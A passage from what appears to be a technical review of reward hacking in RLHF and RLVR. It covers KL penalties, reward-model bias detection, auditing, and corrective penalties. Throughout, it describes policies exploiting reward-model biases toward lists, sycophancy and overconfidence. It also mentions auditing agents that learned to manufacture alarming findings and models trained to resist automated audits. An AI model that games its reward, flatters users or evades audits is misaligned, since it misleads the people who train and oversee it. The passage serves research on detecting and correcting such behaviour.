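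A KL penalty doesn't always help, and it can undo an improvement. It made little difference in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, even with a weight of 0.1. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In one version, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, which the checker rejected on the other 63. Because the problems shared parameters, those rejections made the wrong answer less likely even on the problem where the checker accepted it. Accuracy reached 97.8 per cent. A penalty with $\beta=0.3$ pulled the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of accepted answers, right and wrong, and accuracy fell to 82.1 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix is better than the one training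 would reach. Their model had about 100,000 parameters and they planted the wrong answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no penalty computed only from the information that training produces, KL or otherwise, can guarantee to reduce accepted wrong answers without also reducing right ones. Two worlds can have the same checker, but the accepted right answers in one are the accepted wrong answers in the other. The rewards, the policy and the reference policy are identical in both worlds, so any penalty computed from them produces the same update. If that update reduces wrong answers in one world, it reduces right answers in the other. A penalty may still succeed on a particular task, however.

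### How developers loosen the constraint

Many recent training recipes set $\beta$ to a small value or zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites one project whose developers argued that there is no need to suppress a large divergence if it supports better reasoning. Their argument is sensible when the checker is reliable.

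*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that a run can look like a success when the penalty is too weak. The reward rises, but the KL divergence climbs without limit and scores on a separate evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The collection recommends a $\beta$ of at least 0.001. But at that value, an offset of 0.006 would be enough to take a trait from 0.1 to 20 per cent of responses if training reached the optimal policy. In such a run, the length of training limits how common the trait becomes far more than the penalty does.

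Removing the penalty also gives common behaviours an advantage over rare ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in a simple model with no penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate of $p_i a_i-p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two outcomes have equal, above-average rewards, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. A common format that the reward model overrates can therefore displace a rarer one with the same score.

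Some developers keep the KL penalty but change the reference policy during training. In long runs, the penalty can dominate training and stall progress. To address this, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) occasionally replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, so the divergence starts again from zero.

Each stage multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling, so $k$ stages multiply it by $e^{kr/\beta}$. Ackermann and colleagues show that if every stage reaches its best policy, the result is the same as one stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. At $\beta=0.3$, a half-point offset raises a trait from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of responses in the first stage. Four more stages raise it to 2.7, 13, 44 and 81 per cent. The trait adds at most 0.3 nats to the divergence in each stage, but by the end it accounts for 5.1 nats of divergence from the original policy.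 A developer who recorded only the distance from the latest reference policy would miss most of the change.

In practice, resets can do better than this equivalence suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and lowering $\beta$ alone did not match this. Two of the other three models also improved, and the third did slightly worse. The proxy scores behaved roughly as the equivalence predicts, so the gain must have come from the path training took. *What Broke & Why* still favours keeping the original reference policy, because each reset weakens the link to the base model's abilities.

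**Estimating the divergence.** A penalty can also be weaker than its $\beta$ implies because of how developers estimate the KL divergence. They calculate it from the tokens (pieces of text) that the policy samples. Let $\rho$ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's own. One common estimate, K1, is $-\ln\rho$, and another, K3, is $\rho-1-\ln\rho$. Both are correct on average, but K3 fluctuates less.

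A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct training signal. When the parameters change, they alter the estimate for any given response, and they also alter which responses the policy samples. If developers put the estimate in the *loss*, the quantity that the software differentiates directly, they capture only the first effect. If they subtract it from the reward, they capture only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities always add up to one. The four combinations that Shah and colleagues compared work out as follows:

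| Estimate and position | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | A penalty on a different divergence | Stable, with lower scores |

The last combination penalises, token by token, the divergence with the two policies swapped. For a habit that depends on a single token, going from 0.1 to 20 per cent then adds 0.22 nats of divergence, a quarter of the usual amount. At $\beta=0.05$, the offset needed to bring the habit to 20 per cent falls from 0.28 to 0.06. With a half-point offset, the swapped version is slightly stricter, and the habit reaches 90 per cent instead of 96. Two training runs with the same reported $\beta$ can therefore give quite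 different protection against a small bias.

With Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta=0.05$, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject. These runs were graded against known answers, so they don't test whether the correct estimator would suppress a bias. Scores fell as $\beta$ rose, which confirms that a strong penalty lowers performance when the grader is accurate.

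### Keeping to responses the reward model knows

If a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar responses, it makes sense to measure familiarity directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its own training data. A token counts as *unsupported* if the model assigns it almost no probability at that point in a response.

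The method trains with the PPO algorithm, which estimates how much reward a partly written response will eventually receive. The method sets this estimate to the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, but it can still shift probability among supported ones without limit.

Dai and colleagues tested whether this distinction identifies unreliable scores. Using an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they compared responses from training with responses from the initial policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1 per cent when some tokens were unsupported. Unsupported tokens became more common as the standard methods began to over-optimise. They stayed rare with the new method, and the gold score kept rising for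 all three proxy sizes, even at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already got worse.

None of this would stop a bias towards bulleted lists. Preference data is full of lists, so their tokens are supported and the method leaves their inflated scores unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training converges on the policy that the reward model scores highest among those using only supported tokens. If developers relax the KL penalty because unfamiliar responses are now under control, the policy will be freer to exploit biases in how familiar responses are scored. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model and targets errors on unfamiliar responses. Pessimistic reward models, which lower a score when it is uncertain, mostly target the same errors.

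### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, does not limit how far the policy can move. It penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, which measures how sharply the average score changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Training then favours broad plateaus over narrow peaks. If similar responses deserve similar rewards, a narrow peak is probably a scoring error. For example, a judge might give top marks to a wrong answer only when it contains a particular string of brackets.

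The software applies the penalty by taking a tiny step along the gradient, recalculating the gradient and comparing the two gradients. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method beat reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent for no regularisation. The advantage over the KL penalty was under two points for the two smaller models. With the language-model judge on GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 67.8 per cent of problems, compared with 55.5 per cent with the KL penalty. But GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the AlpacaFarm preferences and judged the final answers, so exploiting its biases would also have raised the measured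 win rate.

A bias towards something familiar can form a plateau in the reward. Suppose one parameter controls the share $q$ of answers with lists through a logistic curve, and lists earn an undeserved $b$ points. The slope of the average reward is then $b\,q(1-q)$, which is steepest when half the answers have lists and almost zero when all of them do. Gradient regularisation therefore resists the habit while it is spreading, but applies almost no pressure once it is universal. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour "flat but incorrect maxima", and could even cause reward hacking if the reward has them, though they did not see this in their experiments.

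One of those experiments comes close to testing a familiar bias. The rule-based reward for GSM8K gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right layout, and ordinary training concentrated too much on layout. With gradient regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 52.1 to 56.2 per cent, while its layout became only slightly less consistent. The method restored some balance between the two rewards, but the policy still learned to produce the layout that earned the easier one. Nobody has yet shown that either method stops a policy from exploiting a fixed offset on responses like those in the reward model's training data.

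### What the penalty is good for

The KL penalty requires only a copy of the reference policy and one extra pass through it for each response. It can also steady training for reasons unrelated to the reward model's bias. In large systems, the copy of the policy that generates responses often lags several updates behind the copy being trained. When Shah and colleagues trained models this way, runs without a penalty became unstable. A $\beta$ of only 0.005 steadied training when the K1 estimator was used in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss.

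The main advantage of a KL penalty over the alternatives is that it limits the effect of a bias whether or not anyone knows the bias exists. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses change by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores. This bound is weak if errors are heavy-tailed and $\Delta$ can be very large.

Moya and colleagues derive a limit on KL divergence that also covers a policy partway through idealised training. If a response earns 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, and the reference policy passes a share $p_0$ of the time, the divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$. The probability of any given kind of error can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. For a model that starts with a 60 per cent pass rate, $\beta=0.05$ allows up to 8 nats. The limit on the change in probability is then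 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of no more than ten percentage points this way would require $\beta=20$, at which even the best policy would raise its pass rate only to 61 per cent.

The guarantee is therefore too weak to rely on at the values developers use. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage without repairing the reward. The penalty can still give evaluators time to notice a problem. With a half-point offset in its favour, a trait that starts in one in a thousand responses settles at 13 per cent of responses when $\beta=0.1$ and 96 per cent when $\beta=0.05$. Even at 13 per cent, the trait is common enough for an evaluator to spot in a modest sample.

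## Which measurements reveal an exploited bias?

To show that a policy has exploited a bias, developers need evidence that the reward model overrates a trait and that this overrating caused the trait to spread during training. No single measurement provides both. The measurements that are easiest to collect are vague, though any training run produces them. More specific ones work only if someone already suspects a particular trait.

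| Measurement | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL curves | Training logs | Whether the answers got better |
| Independent judge | A second grader | Any bias the graders share |
| Matched pairs | A named trait that can be edited in or out | Whether the policy will exploit it |
| Comparison within a task | A named trait and scored responses from training | Pressure from other tasks or shared parameters |
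| Trait rates over training | A named trait and a large sample | Why the rate changed |

### Reward and KL curves

A rising reward shows that training is changing the policy, but not whether the change is an improvement. In the condolence-letter example, the average score kept rising while the true reward peaked and then collapsed.

The KL divergence is a little more useful, because it limits how common any trait can have become. If a run has moved 0.1 nats from the reference policy, a trait that started in 0.1 per cent of responses can't have passed about 4 per cent. At 6 nats the same trait could exceed 90 per cent, so the limit no longer rules out much. Small changes in a rare trait barely affect the divergence. An increase from 0.1 to 0.275 per cent of responses requires only 0.001 nats.

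### An independent judge

Comparing the reward model's scores with those of a second grader, human or model, measures the proxy-gold gap. The scores have to be on a common scale, and win rate is a convenient one. If the reward model prefers the trained policy's answer to the reference policy's on 80 per cent of prompts, and people prefer it on 55 per cent, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Random error also produces a gap between the reward model's score and the judge's that widens while the answers keep improving, so a gap alone doesn't prove bias. A fall in the judge's score is stronger evidence, because random error doesn't cause one if it is light-tailed and independent of quality.

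The judge also has to be free of the bias in question. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three commercial language models chose the more sycophantic of two answers roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Such judges would tend to score an increase in sycophancy as an improvement. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own evaluation, which uses a language-model judge.

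### Do benchmarks of reward models predict the gap?

Before optimising against a reward model, developers usually check it on a benchmark that tests whether it scores good answers above bad ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on existing benchmarks were only weakly related to the performance of policies optimised against the reward models.

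They worked mainly on mathematics, where correctness gives an undisputed true reward, and tested 14 public reward models. For each one they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples per problem and fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues twice, to the true reward ($f$) and to the reward model's score ($g$). Their *degree of over-optimisation* is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

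$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the furthest point reached. A reward model whose curve matches the true one has $\gamma=0$. Across reward models, the measure accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in how well policies actually performed after PPO training ($r^2>0.7$). But measuring one reward model takes over half a million responses, with 1,024 for each of 500 problems.

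Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 cheaper benchmark designs by how well their scores predicted $\gamma$. These six show the pattern, for a 7-billion-parameter policy specialised in mathematics:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | How the benchmark scores them | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | From an unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.03 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | From an unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.18 |
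| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | From a randomly chosen model | One pair | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right answer must beat every wrong one | 0.94 |

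The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the design in the top row, which predicts almost nothing. One reason is that people skip steps when they write solutions. Their answers averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could separate right answers from wrong ones by length or style without checking the mathematics. RM-Bench, a later benchmark built to test resistance to style, uses the three-styles design, which predicts better. But three versions of one answer are still similar, and a reward model has to score far more varied responses during training.

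The benchmark design that best predicted $\gamma$ was not the best predictor of PPO results. A design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark purely to match $\gamma$. Another explanation they give is that best-of-n depends on which answer scores highest, while PPO learns from the whole range of scores. With 14 reward models, the difference could also be chance.

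Outside mathematics, the recommended design did better than both existing benchmarks on code. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative relationship with the behaviour of the selected responses. The recommended design's scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with that behaviour, although the linear relationship was not significant. Even a benchmark that predicted $\gamma$ perfectly would only rank reward models by how badly they mislead a policy, without showing whether the bias favoured lists, flattery or something else.

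### Matched pairs

To test a particular trait, an evaluator can make two versions of the same answer, one with the trait and one without, and have the reward model score both. Write $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ for the two versions of answer $i$. With $N$ pairs, the statistic is the average difference:

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big],\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

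where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If they vary by about one point, 400 pairs pin down the average to within 0.1 points either way.

A matched pair should isolate the part of the reward tilt that comes from the list itself, because both answers are equally correct. The tilt compares answers as they naturally occur, so if lists tend to come with correct answers, the tilt towards lists also includes the reward for correctness.

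Comparing an answer with an edited version isolates the effect of a trait only if the edit changes nothing else. A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also fix its grammar or change its tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore uses a model to rewrite the original with the trait added, then to rewrite the result with the trait removed, and compares the two rewrites. Both contain the model's incidental changes, so the effects of those changes largely cancel.

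The paper uses pairs of this kind for five traits, with 100 prompts for each trait and three human judgements per pair. It reports a *skew rate*, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the trait, and a *miscalibration rate*, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. A high skew rate can occur with a low miscalibration rate. Models chose the list version 89.5 per cent of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the four reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs. For vague answers and needless jargon, they disagreed more than half the time.

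For sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6 per cent of pairs but chose the sycophantic version only slightly less often than people did. The disagreements must therefore run in both directions in nearly equal numbers, which makes them closer to random error than to bias. The model's skew rate minus the human rate is thus better than miscalibration for detecting bias. With 100 pairs, each rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

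Skew also does not measure the size of a bias. If two versions differ only in their formatting, a constant offset of 0.01 points produces a skew of 100 per cent, just as an offset of 2 would. The exponential formula uses the average difference $\bar d$ instead, and the odds of the trait depend on $\bar d/\beta$ after the trait's value to people is subtracted from $\bar d$.

Matched pairs can show that a trait causes a higher score, because the evaluator changes the trait deliberately. They can't show that a policy will exploit this, since the policy may never produce the trait. The results also apply only to the answers tested. A reward model can score lists accurately in the starting policy's answers but overrate them in the stranger answers that appear later. The next section discusses a proof that audits on fixed data are insufficient.

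### Comparing responses to the same task

Many training runs already produce the data for another test. GRPO, for instance, scores a group of responses to each prompt. An evaluator can label each response for the trait and compare the average rewards of those with it and those without it. For $K$ tasks, a useful summary is the average within-task covariance:

$$\hat C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x}\hat p_x(1-\hat p_x)\,\big(\bar r_{x,1}-\bar r_{x,0}\big)$$

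Here $\hat p_x$ is the share of responses to task $x$ that have the trait, and $\bar r_{x,1}$ and $\bar r_{x,0}$ are the average rewards with and without it. Tasks where all or none of the responses have the trait contribute nothing. In idealised training without a KL penalty, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the trait rate by $\eta\hat C$, so $\hat C$ estimates how strongly the reward currently raises or lowers the trait rate. Recalculating it from each batch tracks the policy as it changes, which a fixed set of pairs can't do.

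The comparison has to be made within each task. Suppose there are equal numbers of answers to easy and hard questions, and lists appear in half of the easy answers and a tenth of the hard ones. Easy answers score 0.9 on average and hard ones 0.3, with or without a list. If the evaluator pools all the answers, those with lists average 0.80 and the rest 0.51, even though lists earn no credit on either kind of question.

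Rare traits are a practical problem because a trait that appears in one response in a thousand will appear in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 responses.

OpenAI's audit of creature words was a comparison of this kind, so it couldn't separate the effect of the words from that of the playfulness that tends to come with them. Matched pairs made from the same responses can isolate the effect of the words.

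Until recently, most arguments about why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning were qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that measures the training pressures behind changes in how often a trait appears. The researchers verified it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause.

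The within-task covariance can't reveal an exploited bias on its own, because it may have the wrong sign. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. Among answers to the same problem, longer ones were on average less likely to be correct, so the covariance between reward and log length was negative. Yet the average answer grew from 585 tokens to about 960 in ten steps and passed 2,000 by step 40. With a different prompt, which demanded an answer within 32 tokens, the covariance was also negative, but the answers shrank from about 29 tokens to 8.

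Shared parameters are the reason, because some combinations of them affect the policy's behaviour far more than others. Lin and colleagues split the covariance into contributions from separate directions in parameter space. Let $c_k$ be the contribution of direction $k$, and let $\mu_k$ measure how strongly a small step in that direction changes the policy's responses. Then, for plain gradient ascent,

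$$\text{covariance}=\sum_k c_k+\text{remainder},\qquad \text{initial growth in length}=\sum_k \mu_k\,c_k$$

Suppose one very sensitive direction, with $\mu=50$, contributes 0.01 to the covariance, and the rest, each with $\mu=1$, together contribute −0.03. The covariance is −0.02, but the growth, which weights each contribution by its $\mu$, is 0.5 − 0.03 = +0.47. In the trained model, the most sensitive direction had a $\mu$ 10 to 100 times larger than most others, and it corresponded to a habit of writing out longer reasoning.

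Lin and colleagues calculated the weighted sum before training, and it correctly predicted the direction of change in all three settings they tried. Three settings is a small sample, and all of them used the same small model. The formula also leaves out details of real optimisers, and when they replayed the exact first update, the net effect on length was slightly negative. The prediction did hold for the trend over the early steps.

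Nothing in this experiment rewarded length, so there was no length bias to exploit, though anyone who watched the answers grow would probably have suspected one. Lin and colleagues also calculated a modified first step that gave less weight to the most sensitive directions. They estimate that this step would remove 85 to 87 per cent of the lengthening and keep 87 to 96 per cent of the gain in accuracy. A trait can therefore spread even when its $\hat C$ is negative, and its spread doesn't prove that the reward favours it.

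### Trait rates over training

The most direct measurement is to count. An evaluator samples responses from successive checkpoints and records how many have the trait. If the suspect reward applies only under some condition, such as a particular personality, the counts should be split by it. The statistic is then a difference between two changes in log-odds:

$$L=\left[\ln\frac{q_A}{1-q_A}-\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\right]-\left[\ln\frac{q_B}{1-q_B}-\ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}\right]$$

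where $p$ is the trait rate before training, $q$ is the rate after it, and the reward applies under condition $A$ but not $B$. If the trait grows only where it earns a reward, $L$ is positive. That supports the reward as the cause, because a change affecting all prompts equally would cancel out.

A value near zero is harder to interpret. Creature words had a value near zero because their use grew about equally with and without the Nerdy instructions. Either transfer from Nerdy training or an unrelated cause could explain this. An otherwise identical training run without the suspect reward would distinguish the two. The experiments with a 0.5 bonus included such a control, but it is expensive for a large commercial model.

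**How many responses?** Suppose a trait rises from $p_1=0.1$ per cent of responses to $p_2=0.275$ per cent. The ratio is the one OpenAI reported for "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the starting rate is an assumption. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of responses needed from each model is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 9{,}600$$

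where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Even then the evaluator is comparing only about 10 examples with 26.

A test of a few hundred prompts is far too small here. A sample of 300 responses from the newer model has a 44 per cent chance of containing no examples. To reach significance, the evaluator would need at least six examples from the newer model and none from the older one, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

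Several things push the number higher:

- Responses to the same prompt resemble one another. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the evaluator needs about 18,000 from each model.
- A language model that labels responses makes mistakes. If it catches every real example but also flags 1 per cent of the others, the measured rates become 1.1 and 1.27 per cent, and the requirement rises to about 61,000. (Counting a word avoids this.)
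- Splitting by condition multiplies the uncertainty. With 9,600 responses for each model under each condition, $L$ is significant only if the odds grew about 2.8 times as much under one condition as under the other.

Detecting a change in a trait takes far fewer responses when they come from the type of prompt where the trait is most common. If it appears in 5 per cent of responses to such prompts and rises by a factor of 2.75, to 13.75 per cent, about 170 responses from each model are enough. It is therefore useful to split counts by type of prompt early, even before anyone has a theory about the bias.

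### A trait nobody thought to count

All the trait-based tests require naming the trait, and most work on debiasing starts from a short list of traits. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, for example, covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and states in its limitations section that it is unclear how well the method extends to other traits.

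If the unknown trait is a word, an evaluator can find it by comparing the frequency of every common word before and after training. This would have flagged "goblin" even if nobody had suspected it. However, testing 1,000 words at the 5 per cent level produces about 50 false alarms by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of responses needed in the example from 9,600 to about 29,000. Evaluators can also control false alarms by looking for candidate words in one half of the data and testing them in the other.

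Detecting a bias towards a trait that isn't a single word requires a method that can describe the trait. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for the scores that a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave to each of 50 pairs of responses, and kept those that passed a counterfactual check. Merging similar explanations left six candidate mechanisms that a policy might exploit, which were more specific than labels like "length" or "confidence". A sample of 50 pairs will mostly reveal common biases, though. A bias that affects one pair in a hundred has only a 39 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

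*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for rare errors more deliberately. Its premise is that each reward model makes its own mistakes, so a list of attributes drawn up in advance predicts them poorly. The method uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search towards responses it misjudges, such as a good answer with a low score. This produces a set of failures, but someone still has to work out what they have in common.

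The same approach works on a policy's outputs. After their auditing models learned to manufacture alarming findings, Rosu and Wang used it to study what later versions had learned. They had a small language model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts in one paragraph, grouped similar summaries, and named each group by what set it apart from the others. This produced 14 types of strategy without anyone having to specify them beforehand, and the researchers could track each type's share through training for five versions of the set-up. But a one-paragraph summary would probably leave out a verbal tic, so the choice of what to summarise still limits what the method can find.

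Evaluators can also look at a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares these activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions of the model on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to that subject, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference back into the model's activations, it wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An evaluator could therefore learn what the fine-tuning was about without guessing which prompts would reveal it.

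It is less clear how well this would work for a biased reward. Narrow fine-tuning pushes a model towards a single subject, whereas a large reinforcement learning run changes many things at once, and a tendency to mention goblins would be a small part of the total change. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active across several exploited biases, but in a model that had been deliberately trained on dozens of them.

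Lin and colleagues' sensitive directions offer a way to look for traits before training. They estimated the directions from the untrained model's own responses, without rewards or correct answers, then shifted the weights along one and observed what changed. In Qwen3-0.6B, a single shift made answers 4.2 times longer and raised accuracy on new problems by 13.8 percentage points. Across five combinations of model and prompt, the shift that helped either lengthened the reasoning or tightened the answer's format. They used a model they had already trained to set the size of the main shift, but finding the direction required no training. An evaluator could use such a test to guess which habits a training run is likely to amplify, then build matched pairs for them.

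None of these methods is dependable against a model that hides what it has learned. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 test on which automated auditing systems like those used in production largely failed against models trained to resist them. A policy that has only picked up a habit of writing lists has not been trained to resist auditing, so its habit should be easier to find.

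## Can the bias be corrected without creating another?

Developers can subtract a known bias from the reward, but it is harder to tell whether this has improved the policy. The correction may lower the true reward or make a different unwanted trait more common, and tests of the reward model on a fixed set of responses can miss both problems.

### The smallest penalty that works

Suppose developers want to stop training from making a trait more common than it was under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that achieves this. Recall that the trait rate rises only if $m_1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference responses with the trait, exceeds $m_0$, the average over those without it. Subtracting $\lambda$ points from every response with the trait multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The smallest sufficient penalty makes the two averages equal:

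$$\lambda^{*}(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero on prompts where training would not have raised the trait rate. Theorem 6 in the paper proves that, of all the policies that keep the trait at or below its reference rate, the penalised one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that unpenalised training would have produced. This is because, for a given prompt, the penalty is the same for every response with the trait. It therefore changes how often the trait appears, but not the relative frequencies among responses with the trait or among those without it.

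If the bias is a pure offset $b$, the penalty $\lambda^{*}$ equals $b$. When lists and plain answers are equally good, the offset gives $m_1=e^{b/\beta}m_0$, so $\lambda^{*}=\beta\ln e^{b/\beta}=b$ at every value of $\beta$.

If the trait also affects quality, the penalty can be larger or smaller than the bias. Suppose a list is worth 0.2 points to people and the reward model gives it 0.7. The bias is 0.5, but the penalty is 0.7 because it keeps lists at their reference rate, even though people would prefer more of them. Now suppose agreeing with a false claim makes an answer 1 point worse, the reward model overrates agreement by 1.5 points, and the reference policy agrees 20 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 20 per cent, while subtracting the full 1.5 would cut agreement to about 0.5 per cent at $\beta=0.25$. So the theorem gives the smallest change that stops training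 from making sycophancy worse, which can leave much of the bias in place.

Even so, a penalty smaller than the bias can help a lot. In the condolence-letter example at $\beta=0.1$, the reward model overrates bulleted letters by 1.5 points, but subtracting 0.62 points from them raises the true reward from 0.16 to 0.99.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the *average* trait rate from rising, though the rate can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose the reward model overrates a trait by 0.6 points on half of all prompts but not on the rest, and the trait rate starts at 20 per cent on every prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, a single penalty of 0.50 keeps the average at 20 per cent, but the rate doubles to 40 per cent on the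 biased prompts and falls almost to zero on the others.

### The detector has to survive training too

To apply the penalty, developers need a detector that recognises the trait during training. It could be another language model, a small classifier, or a *linear probe*, which detects the trait from a network's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is hard to detect, because a response can endorse a user's view through selective framing without stating it. A policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

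A correction can fail even if the detector misses only a small share of the responses that the bias favours. Suppose the half-point offset favours agreement, 20 per cent of reference responses agree, and the detector misses one kind of agreement that makes up a twentieth of those that agree. The penalty cancels the offset on the agreement that is detected, but the missed kind keeps its full advantage. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy agrees 68 per cent of the time, while the agreement rate measured by the detector falls from 19 per cent to 8.

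Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a linear probe's agreement signal from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports on real training runs in which researchers penalised response length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO for 600 steps at $\beta=0.02$. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of response. They trained four models at each penalty level and tested all twelve.

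| | Untrained | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

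For the open questions, each model gave its best guess and the probability that it was right. Calibration error is the typical gap between that stated confidence and the model's accuracy. The heavier penalty shortened responses, as the researchers intended, but the models gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. Their stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

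According to the researchers, shortening an answer often removes its hedges, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. They use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

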